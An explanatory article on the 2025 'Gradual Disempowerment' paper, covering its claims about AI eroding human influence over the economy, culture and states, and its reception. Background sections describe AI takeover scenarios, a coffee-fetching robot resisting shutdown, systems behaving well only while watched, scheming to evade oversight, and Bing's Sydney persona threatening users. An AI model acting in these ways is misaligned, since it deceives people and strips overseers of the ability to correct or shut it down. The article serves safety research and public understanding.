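# The January 2025 "Gradual Disempowerment" paper and the AI safety debate it started

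## Background: AI risk as it was discussed at the start of 2025

Gradual disempowerment is a hypothetical process in which people slowly, and in the end irreversibly, lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI systems take over the work people do in them, without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen, and people in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have debated it since. At the start of 2025, most work on AI catastrophe was instead about a person using AI as a weapon or an AI turning on the people who built it. The debate over the paper uses terms from that earlier work, and some of the disagreement arises because people use those terms differently.

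### Alignment, of machines and of institutions

An AI system is aligned to the degree that it does what humans want. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and a system can learn something other than what they intended. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert survey for policymakers, describes two experiments in which this happened. In one, human graders had too little time to check an AI system's summaries properly, and training on their feedback made the summaries more convincing but less accurate, with invented quotations that the graders took for real. In the other, researchers rewarded a game-playing system for collecting a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot.

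The definition leaves open whether the wishes that count are those of the developer, the company running the system, the user, or society. These can easily differ. For example, a chatbot that talks lonely customers into a longer subscription may be aligned with the company that operates it.

Researchers also differ in how broadly they define alignment and misalignment. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind research plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) count as misalignment only cases where an AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and they acknowledge that others use the term more broadly. Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which any system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. They apply the word to "societal systems", the large structures that people take part in and depend on, chiefly the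 economy, culture and states.

The word "alignment" can describe institutions as well as AI models. A hospital that earns a fee for every operation may perform more surgery than its patients need, much as a model rewarded by hurried graders may produce summaries that only sound right. Both can happen without bad intentions when the reward drifts from the purpose. Using one word for both lets the six authors ask what keeps an economy doing what people want and what happens if that goes away, as engineers ask about a model. They do not claim that today's institutions are just or that they satisfy everyone. But the shared word is ambiguous, because "we solved alignment" can now mean either that the machines obey their operators or that civilisation as a whole serves people, which are very different achievements.

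### Existential catastrophe without extinction

Kulveit and colleagues describe the outcome they fear as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers more than human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), where he counted a risk as existential if it could prematurely wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential". He sorted such risks into four classes, only one of which requires humanity to die out. In the other three, humanity might survive but stagnate permanently, far below the technology it could have reached, reach that technology in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reach it in good shape and later ruin its prospects.

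Bostrom puts survivable outcomes in the same category as extinction partly because of how many people could live in the future. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length lie ahead. Nearly everything at stake is then in the future, so an event that permanently spoils the future is nearly as bad as extinction, even if the people alive at the time suffer little. The argument depends on giving future lives the same weight as present ones, an assumption Bostrom states but does not try to prove.

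Another philosopher, Ord (2020), described the idea in *The Precipice* as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". One of his categories is the unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form. Some dystopias have a tyrant who wants them, but the EA Forum's entry on the subject explains that others could persist even though nobody wants them. The entry borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's example of a society where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, but it continues because no one can safely be the first to stop.

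Kulveit and colleagues use "disempowered" to mean unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. People in that condition might still be well fed and well entertained. If the condition were permanent, the authors would call it an existential catastrophe, since humanity could no longer direct its own future. They also think it could end in extinction. A loss of influence that people could later reverse would not count as an existential catastrophe under this definition, even if it did harm for a century.

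Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys several competing definitions, some based on lost potential and others on lost expected value. Bostrom's wording alone also leaves open whether a future run by thriving machine minds would be a catastrophe, because his "humanity" covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, whatever its species.

### Misuse and abrupt takeover

According to Kulveit and colleagues, two scenarios had motivated most work on existential risk from AI by January 2025. The simpler one is deliberate misuse, such as a person using an AI system to carry out a cyberattack or build a new biological weapon.

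Concern about misuse led to tests for dangerous capabilities. As Shah and colleagues describe it, researchers choose tasks that stand in for the harmful skill, decide what score would indicate that serious misuse is possible, and run the model. If the model scores below that threshold, they can argue that it can't enable serious misuse and needs no special safeguards. Otherwise, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors how people use it, restricts access to vetted customers, and guards its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) against theft. A red team then attacks those safeguards. The team gets advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, to make up for the extra effort a determined criminal might put in.

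The other scenario is abrupt takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize control quickly, perhaps after a period of deception. The argument for it starts from the observation that most goals are easier to achieve if nobody can interfere. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. A system that can tell when people are watching may also learn to behave well only under observation, as a dog may learn to stay off the sofa only while its owner is at home. Its developers would then see good behaviour in every test until the system had enough power to stop pretending.

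In January 2025 the evidence that AI systems could come to undermine human control was limited but growing. The *International AI Safety Report* said that experts agreed existing systems could not do this, but that the skills required had advanced modestly. For example, evaluators found that OpenAI's o1 model had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming, which means pursuing goals by evading oversight. Mathematical results also suggested that most goals lead a capable system to seek power, though some of the key models behind these results relied on the false assumption that every way of generalising from training is equally likely.

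Research on AI takeover aimed first at making models honest and keeping them under control. Shah and colleagues describe two lines of defence. First, better oversight should produce a model that does not pursue the wrong goals. Such oversight includes using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Second, in case the model pursues the wrong goals anyway, developers treat it as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring its actions.

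Misuse and takeover both involve an adversary, either the user or the AI, and most of the safeguards work by detecting and obstructing it. Shah and colleagues have a separate category, structural risks, for harms that arise among many people, organisations and AI systems, and that no change to one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would have prevented. They put these outside the scope of their plan, arguing that each tends to need its own remedy and that an AI developer cannot supply the new norms and institutions involved. They still expected some technical work to help, for instance by letting regulators hold models to loosely worded standards.

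The *International AI Safety Report* also fits the paper's description of the field. It distinguishes "active" loss of control, where AI systems work to undermine human oversight, from "passive" loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand over decisions that are too fast or complex to check, stop checking because they trust the system, or delegate more than they would like in order to keep up with a competitor. Active scenarios had received most of the attention, and there had been "particularly limited study" of passive ones. Some researchers had warned about slow loss of control well before 2025, but most work focused on other risks. Even in June 2025, *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) framed the central problem as a tradeoff between the two familiar dangers of misalignment and misuse, because an AI that reliably obeys people will also obey those who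 want to do harm.

### One person and one machine, or many of each

At the start of 2025, most alignment research studied a single AI system and the people giving it instructions. The terminology for this comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which classified cases by the number of humans and then the number of AI systems. Single-single alignment means that one AI system reliably does what one person wants, or what one institution wants if it is united enough to act as a person. Multi-multi cases involve many humans and many AI systems.

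Suppose a driver asks a navigation app for the fastest way home, and the app finds a quiet side street. This is successful single-single alignment, in which one AI system does what one user wants. If every driver's app finds the same street, the street jams and the traffic disturbs residents who weren't using the apps, even though every app is working correctly.

Critch and Krueger thought that success with one person and one powerful system would soon give way to a situation with more people and more systems. Outsiders would want a share of the control, and the system's creators might fall out over how to use it. The creators would also have reason to sell copies, and rival laboratories would have reason to build their own. Critch and Krueger considered it an open question whether ordinary politics could manage the many people and systems involved. As a hopeful example, they cited the Montreal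 Protocol, which restricted ozone-damaging chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. They also cited a worrying one, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from interactions between competing firms' trading algorithms. They recommended working on the problem before it arrived.

Well-served competitors can also end up with an outcome none of them wants. Alexander (2014) called such situations multipolar traps in *Meditations on Moloch*. Each competitor can gain an edge by sacrificing something it values, but once all of them have done so, they have lost both the edge and what they sacrificed.

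Ice hockey helmets are a mild example, which the economist Thomas Schelling made famous in 1978. When players were free to choose, they skated without helmets, but in secret ballots they almost always favoured a rule requiring them (Taipei Times, 2005). "It's foolish not to wear a helmet," one player said in 1969. "But I don't because the other guys don't." EconPort, an economics teaching site, explains that players see and hear slightly better without helmets and look tougher, so each team improves its chances by leaving them off, whatever the other team does. When both teams leave them off, neither gains an advantage and both have more head injuries.

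The National Hockey League required helmets for players entering the league from the 1979–80 season, and the last player without one retired after the 1996–97 season. So competitors can escape this kind of trap, though slowly, when someone has authority over all of them. A government has that authority over companies competing within its country, but nobody has comparable authority over governments competing with one another, which is one reason the trap matters so much to arguments about AI.

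### The six authors

Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas contributed equally to the paper. Kulveit's listed affiliation is the ACS research group at Charles University in Prague, a group he co-founded, and Douglas's is Telic Research. According to his profile on the site of MATS, a research training programme, Kulveit has a doctorate in physics, worked on AI alignment and existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and modelled the spread of COVID-19 during the pandemic.

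Nora Ammann is listed under ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, and Kulveit's group in Prague. The group studies systems made up of humans and AIs, and the Center for Theoretical Study's *Natural and artificial intelligence* names ecology and network theory among its sources. This may help explain why the paper treats markets and models as parts of one system. Deger Turan is affiliated with the AI Objectives Institute and Metaculus, a forecasting platform.

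David Krueger, at Mila and the University of Montreal, co-wrote the 2020 work on single and multiple delegation, so he had been questioning the focus on one system at a time for years. David Duvenaud, a computer science professor at the University of Toronto, had led a team at the AI company Anthropic. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Duvenaud recorded in August 2025, summarized the paper's claim as a loss of control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told".

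Whether that is possible is what divides the paper's readers. If every AI did what its operator wanted, could humanity still lose control?

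## What the paper argues

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people fairly well largely because they have depended on people to function, and that AI could end this dependence even if every AI system obeyed its operator. Their argument depends on machines outcompeting people in almost every role, from paid work and decision-making to art and companionship, but not on a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

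### The six claims

The argument has six steps. Some describe how society works now, and others predict what will happen as AI replaces people.

1. Societal systems are "fairly aligned" today, in that they broadly reward and produce outcomes people want. This is an observation, and the authors add that nothing makes it automatic.
2. People maintain this alignment through deliberate acts, such as voting, and also without trying, because the systems rely on their labour and thought. This is an explanation of the observation, and a reader can accept the observation and still doubt the explanation.
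3. If the systems come to rely less on people, people will have less ability to align them, and outcomes might drift away from what people want. This is a prediction.
4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, which is an observation. The prediction is that AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people do and make the outcomes worse.
5. The systems depend on one another. Companies can use their wealth to influence regulation, for example, and favourable regulation can make them wealthier. From this observation the authors infer that misalignment in one system can aggravate misalignment in the others.
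6. If the systems become more and more misaligned, especially at the same time, people will probably end up disempowered, perhaps to the point where they can't even keep themselves alive. This is a prediction, and the most ambitious of the six claims.

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the shorter version published at the machine learning conference ICML, words claim 4 slightly differently. It warns that AI could amplify existing misalignments by "optimizing these systems more powerfully", which means the harm could come from AI performing its tasks well.

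Much of the argument depends on the explanation in claim 2, which is hard to test. A country's courts might treat people fairly because frightened people would produce less and pay less tax, because judges believe in fairness, or because earlier campaigners won rights that later governments found hard to remove. If beliefs and laws can last without any economic need for people, replacing human labour matters much less. No society has ever run without human labour, so nobody has been able to observe whether they would last. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, writing that the importance of this dependence "can be hard to recognize because we have never seen its absence".

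"Gradual Disempowerment" includes an argument from history. States have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, sometimes within only a few years. But all of those states depended on human work, so their people kept some influence, and regimes that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. The paper warns that AI could remove this limit on how badly an institution can treat people and still survive.

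### Acting and being needed

Explicit alignment means steering a societal system by deliberate acts, such as voting out a government, boycotting a company or going on strike. Implicit alignment is the tendency of a system to serve people because it cannot run without their work, thought or consent. A government that depends on income tax, for instance, has a reason to keep its people healthy and employed whether or not it holds elections.

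A strike involves both explicit and implicit alignment. Workers choose to walk out, but the walkout only hurts an employer who needs them. If machines can replace them the next morning, they still have the right to strike but lose most of their leverage. This helps explain why "Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that explicit alignment will weaken along with the implicit kind. Something similar may apply to voting, though less directly. A government that ignores an election result today risks losing the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, which would matter less if it could do without them.

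Duvenaud summed up the idea in his interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with a podcast: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He said that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. He added that he wouldn't be very scared of a government of machines as long as people were still indispensable in some important roles, but would be much more scared of a human government that could do without him entirely. So the argument is mainly about whether those in office have any practical reason to look after everyone else, and less about whether they are humans or AIs.

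### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and labour's share of income is about 60%. The figures overlap because people spend their wages, so adding them would count some money twice. But they show that people matter to the economy as both its main customers and its main workers.

The paper uses coffee as an example of how consumer demand shapes the economy. People like coffee and will pay for it, so growing, roasting and serving it becomes profitable, and no planner has to order anyone to do it. This works because people have money to spend. Most of them have it because someone pays them to work, and AI could change that.

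Earlier machines also replaced workers, and on the whole people became richer. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, the economist Korinek (2024) compares three periods to explain why AI might be different. In farming economies, land was scarce, and populations grew until incomes fell to subsistence. In industrial economies, output depends on technology, capital and labour, which he writes as *Y = A F(K, L)*. Companies can add machines much faster than populations grow, so labour is the bottleneck, and wages in advanced countries rose in parallel with output, which grew roughly 20-fold.

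Once AI and robots can do anything a worker can, the formula becomes *Y = A F(K, L + M)*, where *M* stands for those machines. The plus sign means that a firm can replace a unit of labour with a unit of *M* and produce the same amount. Since companies can keep building more machines, labour is no longer scarce, and wages fall.

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that would push companies towards AI, even companies whose managers would rather employ people. The most obvious is competition, because a firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does better or more cheaply will lose business to firms that don't. Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours the example of surgery. Once machines operate more safely than people, a hospital that lets a human surgeon operate will look irresponsible, much as if it had let an employee's visiting child do it. Everyone involved might avoid human surgeons even if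 they love them.

Scalability is another reason companies may replace people with AI. Each new surgeon takes many years to train, whereas a company that has trained one AI system can run thousands of copies as soon as it has the computers, and can update them all at once. AI also changes faster than regulators can write rules for it, so a rule meant to keep people involved may come after companies have already reorganised around machines.

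The earliest pressure is what "Gradual Disempowerment" calls anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects AI to read X-rays by the time she qualifies has good reason not to study radiology, and a hospital that expects the same has good reason to stop training radiologists. Both might act years before the AI is good enough. The supply of skilled people then shrinks, which makes the AI more attractive, so the expectation is partly self-fulfilling.

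Economists often reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if AI is better at every task, it is more efficient to use AI where its lead is largest and leave people the tasks where they are least far behind. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but points out that hiring someone has costs besides the wage, such as supervision and the risk of mistakes, and that we don't want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. Korinek adds that comparative advantage guarantees some gain from trade but doesn't determine how large it will be. Horses still have a comparative advantage over engines, but the combustion engine destroyed much of their economic value.

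### Why wages might collapse early

"Gradual Disempowerment" illustrates the effect on pay with a curve in which wages rise for a while, then collapse before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task humans can. The paper adapts the curve from a model in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024).

The model divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by complexity, which Korinek and Suh prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises as computing improves. The tasks complement one another, so having a lot of one is a poor substitute for having enough of another.

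Automating more tasks affects wages in two ways. Machines increase the output of automated tasks, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, just as cheap bricks make a bricklayer's time more valuable. But workers also crowd into the fewer tasks that only people can do, which pushes wages down. If the amount of capital stays fixed, the first effect is larger at low levels of automation and the second is larger at high levels, so wages rise and then fall.

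Korinek and Suh's own starting values show how early the fall can come. Their model economy has 4.6 units of capital and 1 unit of labour, machines can do about 61% of tasks, and labour earns 66% of output. Let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do. Labour stops being scarce when Φ/(1 − Φ) equals the ratio of capital to labour, here 4.6, which happens when Φ reaches about 82%. If the amount of capital stays the same while machines get that far, the model's formulas give these results:

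| | Start | Labour no longer scarce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks machines can do | 61% | 82% |
| Output | 2.14 | 2.80 |
| Wage | 1.40 | 0.50 |

Output has grown by 31% and the wage has fallen by 64%, although 18% of tasks still need a person. From this point, there are more workers than those tasks require. Some of them have to do work that a machine could do, for what the machine would cost, and competition lowers everyone else's wage to the same level.

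Keeping capital fixed exaggerates the fall in wages. In a real economy, high returns would lead investors to build more machines, which would make human-only tasks more valuable again. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and investment, and they treat the fixed-capital case as a lower bound on wages. When they let capital grow and assume that machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while output eventually grows by 18% a year. If machines need only five years, wages collapse after about three.

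But the collapse in those two scenarios depends on the assumption that human work has a maximum complexity and that AI will reach it. Korinek and Suh also simulate an economy with an endless supply of ever harder tasks, where machines become able to do a steady fraction of them each year. In that economy, wages rise indefinitely and output grows at about 2% a year. In a fourth scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but hard tasks remain, and wages start to recover around the ninth year.

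The outlook for wages is worse if the model includes a resource that nobody can make more of, such as minerals. Wages then peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even with an endless supply of hard tasks. So the curve in *Gradual Disempowerment* shows what could happen under one plausible set of assumptions, not what the model predicts will happen.

### Losing a share and losing a livelihood

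People can become disempowered without their pay falling. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks, though they may live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms.

As an example of relative disempowerment, suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital receive 40. If output then grows to 1,000 and workers' share falls from 60% to 10%, their income rises by two thirds, to 100, while the owners' income rises from 40 to 900.

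Most of these workers would probably say that life had improved, and materially they would be right. But their wages used to pay for most of what the economy produced, and now they could pay for at most a tenth of it. Companies would have little reason to consider them when deciding what to invent or where to build. If the workers came to dislike the direction of the economy, they would have less power to change it than their parents had, even though they could buy more.

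However, humanity's share is larger than labour's, because people also own the capital, at least at first, and so receive the 900 units too. This is a large gap in the economic argument taken by itself. When Wiblin raised it, Duvenaud agreed that a good outcome would probably involve well-designed ways of keeping the surplus available to people, but said such protection is much more fragile than it seems.

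His main example was the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had political connections and could see the new industries growing, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He said people who neither produce anything nor understand the machine economy might likewise own most of it on paper and find that nobody respects their claims. But he told 80,000 Hours he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep collecting some small rent forever.

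Duvenaud thinks absolute disempowerment in the economy would come later, after a period that is probably very good for the average person. Goods and services would become much cheaper, and people who had withdrawn from the economy would live comfortably while it grew. After the economy had doubled enough times, some basic resource such as land or energy would become scarce, and people would have to compete with machines for it. An acre that supports one family could instead hold computers that simulate perhaps millions of minds, and the rest of society might come to regard the family as selfish for keeping it. He doesn't consider this exotic, since property taxes already push older people out of houses larger than they need.

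Wiblin suggested that humans would surely have secured a permanent share of the Earth, which would be a trivial concession when machines could use the rest of the solar system. Duvenaud asked who would make that promise. He compared humans to monkeys in a forest at the edge of a growing city. A unified government might decide to protect the forest, but without one the monkeys would have to deal with each neighbour in turn, and eventually one neighbour would want the last piece of forest. He concluded that stable good outcomes probably require strong global coordination, which he also finds frightening because a badly designed version could be permanent.

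### Culture

The argument about culture is the least familiar part of the paper, and Duvenaud credits Kulveit with developing it. In this argument, beliefs, customs and stories spread from mind to mind. Some spread because they help people, like washing hands, while others spread because they are catchy or flattering, and these can harm the people who hold them.

Until now, the harm ideas can do has been limited because they depended on people to carry them. A group whose beliefs ruined it would shrink, be conquered or copy its neighbours, and the beliefs would die out. Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he described as believing in no violence and no sex, and which has since died out. The limit is crude, because it only removes ideas that do severe damage, and it may take generations. According to Duvenaud, it has already weakened, partly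 because societies are rich enough to survive bad ideas and partly because a single global culture leaves fewer separate groups to compete.

AI could remove the limit altogether. If AI systems write stories, hold opinions and learn from one another's output, an idea can survive and spread without benefiting people at all. It could even ruin the people who believe it and still spread among AI systems. AI could also produce new variants of ideas far faster than people can learn which are harmful.

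The paper cites "Sydney" as an early case. Sydney was a persona of the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. It told a journalist that it loved him and threatened other users. Microsoft restrained it within days, but by then people had posted many of the conversations online. Developers later trained other language models on internet text that included these conversations, and some of those models could imitate the character Microsoft had tried to suppress.

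Sydney is a small example, and it still depended on people to spread. They shared the transcripts because they found them funny or alarming. A clearer case of the mechanism the paper describes would be an idea that AI systems kept passing to one another while people ignored or disliked it.

Culture also shows why aligning each AI with its user might not be enough. Many people regret the time they spend on clickbait, and many of its producers know that it's poor, but a producer who switches to something more worthwhile loses viewers to those who don't. Duvenaud points out that if every producer had an obedient AI assistant, the assistants would help them all make more effective clickbait. This is an example of claim 4, because the market already rewards something people don't really want, and AI makes everyone better at supplying it.

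Relative disempowerment in culture would mean that AI produces and selects most of what people read, watch and believe. People might enjoy it more than anything humans ever made, but they would have little say in what their societies value. Control over a popular chatbot would become politically valuable. Duvenaud expects people to fight over how ChatGPT presents controversial subjects, as they used to fight over Wikipedia articles to set the accepted version. Absolute disempowerment would mean a culture that harms people, for instance by spreading beliefs that lead them to neglect or destroy themselves, and that is no longer weakened when they do.

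### The state

States need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and run the administration, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce all three needs. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work does better when they are educated, healthy and willing to pay, and over time citizens have been able to demand a say in government in return. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would have little financial reason to listen to them.

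The closest existing comparison is a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends little on taxing its citizens. Duvenaud mentioned Saudi Arabia, where oil supports a class of well-connected people in undemanding jobs who have very little room for political action. If the analogy holds, AI revenue would make governments less accountable, though research on oil states gives this only qualified support. The comparison also understates the problem in one respect, because an oil state still needs human soldiers, police and officials.

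Security forces matter because their members can refuse orders. Someone planning a coup today has to convince many commanders and soldiers, any of whom might refuse or report the plot. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that control of a robot army would depend on who had administrator access. A government using robots to put down a protest would also not have to worry about police sympathising with the crowd. Duvenaud thinks people will most likely lose their connection to the state gradually, and that a faster seizure of power will then follow. The paper's narrower claim is that people could lose control even without the seizure.

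In law and administration, AI might improve things at first. A politician with good AI advisers may represent voters better than one without. Korinek notes that current law requires politicians, judges and company officers to be human. He expects many professionals to become a "human veneer" that passes on AI advice, because adding their own judgement would often make the advice worse. Such an official would still sign the documents but would no longer decide much. If AI also drafts and applies the laws, they could become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI help, and citizens would struggle even to work out what to object to.

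Under relative disempowerment, citizens might receive excellent public services but have no real say in them. Elections could continue, but Duvenaud expects candidates to promise to protect human jobs and oversight and then find no workable way to slow automation. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would no longer protect basic rights or safety, and citizens would be unable to make it do so.

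People without jobs would have a lot of time for politics and a great deal at stake, so governments might even come to treat them as a problem. Governments that allowed constant agitation might fall behind those that suppressed it. In Wiblin's account, liberal democracy spread alongside industry because educated people with rights made countries richer and stronger. If so, competition between countries, which once favoured democracy, could start to work against it.

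Researchers have begun to examine that last step. At a 2025 workshop that Duvenaud helped organise, one speaker argued that competition between states limits how much they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another participant responded with a game-theory model of only two competing powers, in which both can keep spending heavily on welfare in a stable equilibrium. Whether competition limits welfare spending may therefore depend on how many states are competing.

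### Why the systems may not check one another

Societies normally rely on outside checks to keep institutions behaving well. Governments regulate companies, voters replace governments, and the public can shame both. If AI weakened people's position in the economy, they might use their votes to restore it.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that such repairs can shift the burden from one system to another, and its main example is redistribution. Korinek recommends redistribution as the outline of a solution, because a small part of the rapidly growing output could compensate workers whose labour has lost value, and everyone could end up better off. In the economy described above, where workers receive 100 units and capital receives 900, a 20% tax on capital income would raise 180 units. Giving all of it to the workers would increase their income to 280.

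This would restore their incomes, but almost two thirds of that income would now come from the government, which could cut it at any time. A wage is harder to take away because the employer gets work in return. The government would no longer need these people's taxes or labour, so the payments would depend on their political influence, which AI might be eroding at the same time. Korinek also warns that redistribution could face serious political obstacles.

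Duvenaud thinks that living on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, would also change politics. People who could no longer get ahead by working would get ahead by persuading the government to pay their group more. Because one group's gain would mostly be another's loss, each group would have a reason to want the others less educated and less free to speak. He told 80,000 Hours that this account might be incomplete, because all the groups would share an interest in a larger total payment to humans.

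Influence can also run the other way, from a damaged system into a healthy one. Kulveit and colleagues consider people who try to use the state and public opinion to protect human jobs. Companies that profit from replacing workers will spend some of that profit on lobbying and persuasion, and if they succeed, they will have more to spend next time. AI may also give governments more influence over what their citizens believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. Cultural change could also harm human interests. If people come to see AI systems as admirable and deserving, reserving land or income for humans may look like prejudice, and Duvenaud can imagine that arguing for it would become in effect illegal.

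The checks might still work. The same connections could help as easily as harm, and an alarmed public could demand laws that limit what companies do. "Gradual Disempowerment" is pessimistic because a backup works best when it doesn't share the weakness of the thing it backs up. The economy, culture and the state all depend on people now, and AI could reduce that dependence in all three during the same period. How soon people acted would matter a great deal, because every remedy that relies on political influence becomes harder to use as people lose that influence.

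### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues sort their proposals into four groups, starting with measurement. Ordinary statistics could miss relative disempowerment, since GDP and labour income both rise in the example of tenfold growth in output. The authors therefore want researchers to track AI's share of economic activity, cultural production and government decisions. Some of this is hard to count. If a manager approves whatever an AI recommends, a survey of who makes decisions will still list a human, so researchers would also need to find out how often the manager rejects a recommendation.

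Another group of measures would limit AI's influence directly. Governments could require human oversight of important decisions or tax the revenue that AI generates, and cultural norms could favour human involvement. Korinek and Suh provide some support for such limits. In their model, reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation can also bring workers large gains, but the economy gives up a growing fraction of its potential output.

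The authors concede that the main weakness of restricting AI is that a country or company that does so will fall behind rivals that don't. The restrictions therefore need broad international agreement to last, and even then they might only slow disempowerment.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also suggests strengthening human influence so that people can keep up with faster and more complex institutions. Democratic procedures could become quicker and more representative, and AI systems could explain policies to citizens or argue on their behalf. Duvenaud called this kind of help the biggest reason for hope. A loyal AI that is good at forecasting would warn its user before it was too late and advise them on what to do.

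But he gave two reasons why this might not be enough. People can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as he thinks may have happened before the First World War. Governments also may not let citizens have fully loyal AI. They have good reasons to stop AI from helping people build bombs, and weaker but tempting reasons to stop it from helping them organise an effective protest. He told 80,000 Hours that AI will strengthen both the harmful incentives and people's ability to coordinate against them, and that it isn't at all clear which effect will be stronger.

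The last group, which the authors call system-wide alignment, is more a research programme than a policy. The authors want researchers to study how to keep a whole civilisation of people, institutions and AI systems serving human interests, drawing on fields such as economics, political science and ecology. They recommend few specific measures because this field barely exists. Duvenaud mentioned a later proposal by Jacob Steinhardt, who heads the AI research organisation Transluce. Steinhardt suggested filling the internet with high-quality examples of AI systems doing valuable work in a morally good way, so that new models trained on internet text would be fairly well behaved by default. Duvenaud didn't think this would fully solve any of the problems, but he was glad to have something concrete to discuss.

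The authors acknowledged in January 2025 that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment", and the lay summary of *Position* repeated this in July. The workshop where Steinhardt spoke was about whether any good long-term arrangements exist for a civilisation with AGI. Duvenaud reported that it had produced no decisive answers, only what looked to him like the beginnings of a field.

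## How the paper was launched and how it spread, 2025 to 2026

### The launch

On 28 January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues posted the paper on arXiv, a site where researchers share work without waiting for peer review. They also built a website for it, with a summary and separate pages on the economy, culture, the state, how the three reinforce one another, what might help, related work and the conclusion. Readers can go straight to a single argument, such as the one about culture, and bloggers can link to one short page instead of a long paper.

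Two days later, Kulveit posted the summary on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and the authors announced the paper in a thread on X. LessWrong is a discussion site where much of the informal debate about AI risk takes place. The EA Forum is for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and treat AI as one cause among several.

The summary is only about 450 words long, and probably has many more readers than the paper itself. It starts with the sudden takeover its readers had already heard about, then responds to two doubts they were likely to have: that technology has usually made people better off, and that people would notice what was happening and stop it. The summary spread widely over the next six months. A podcast included a reading from it, a newsletter writer quoted most of it, and it now appears unchanged on the website of a machine learning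 conference.

By April 2025, the paper's LessWrong thread had 52 comments, while its EA Forum thread had four. Kulveit's EA Forum post had a vote score of 36 by 7 February and later reached only about 45, so most of the interest there came in the first week or so.

All four EA Forum comments belong to one exchange. Matthew Barnett started it less than five hours after the post went up, by asking whether a peaceful loss of human power might be a good thing. The rest of the exchange is about whether property and law could protect people from far more capable AIs.

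The LessWrong comments are longer and deal more directly with the paper. One early commenter thought society probably serves people partly because it relies on their work and thought, but expected power to end up with a few humans or with misaligned AIs. The commenter asked for one concrete story, plausible at every step, in which no human ends up in control. One author replied that the paper hadn't said enough about how gradual disempowerment relates to takeover. This author was interested in the subject partly because they thought gradual disempowerment makes a takeover more likely, though the other authors might not agree. The reply was a significant qualification, because the paper had presented the two as contrasting scenarios.

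The post also appeared on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for alignment researchers, where the thread grew to at least 23 comments, so the paper had the attention of people in the field. Comment counts are a poor measure of how many people read something, and an even worse one of how many agree with it. People who follow both LessWrong and the EA Forum may also have joined whichever thread was busier.

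### The first weeks

Other people soon helped the paper reach audiences it might otherwise have missed. On 4 February, a LessWrong podcast of the site's curated and popular posts released a four-minute reading of Kulveit and colleagues' summary. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, summarised the argument in a thread on X. He noted that "gradual" is relative, since the process might take only five to ten years.

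The economist Tyler Cowen wrote about the paper on his widely read blog, Marginal Revolution, because several readers had asked him to. His post, *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), reprints the whole abstract, followed by fewer than 300 words of his own. He called the paper "one of the smarter arguments I have seen" but was far from convinced, mainly because he doubted that AIs would collude against people. The post still brought the abstract to readers who come to the blog for economics and may never look at an AI safety forum.

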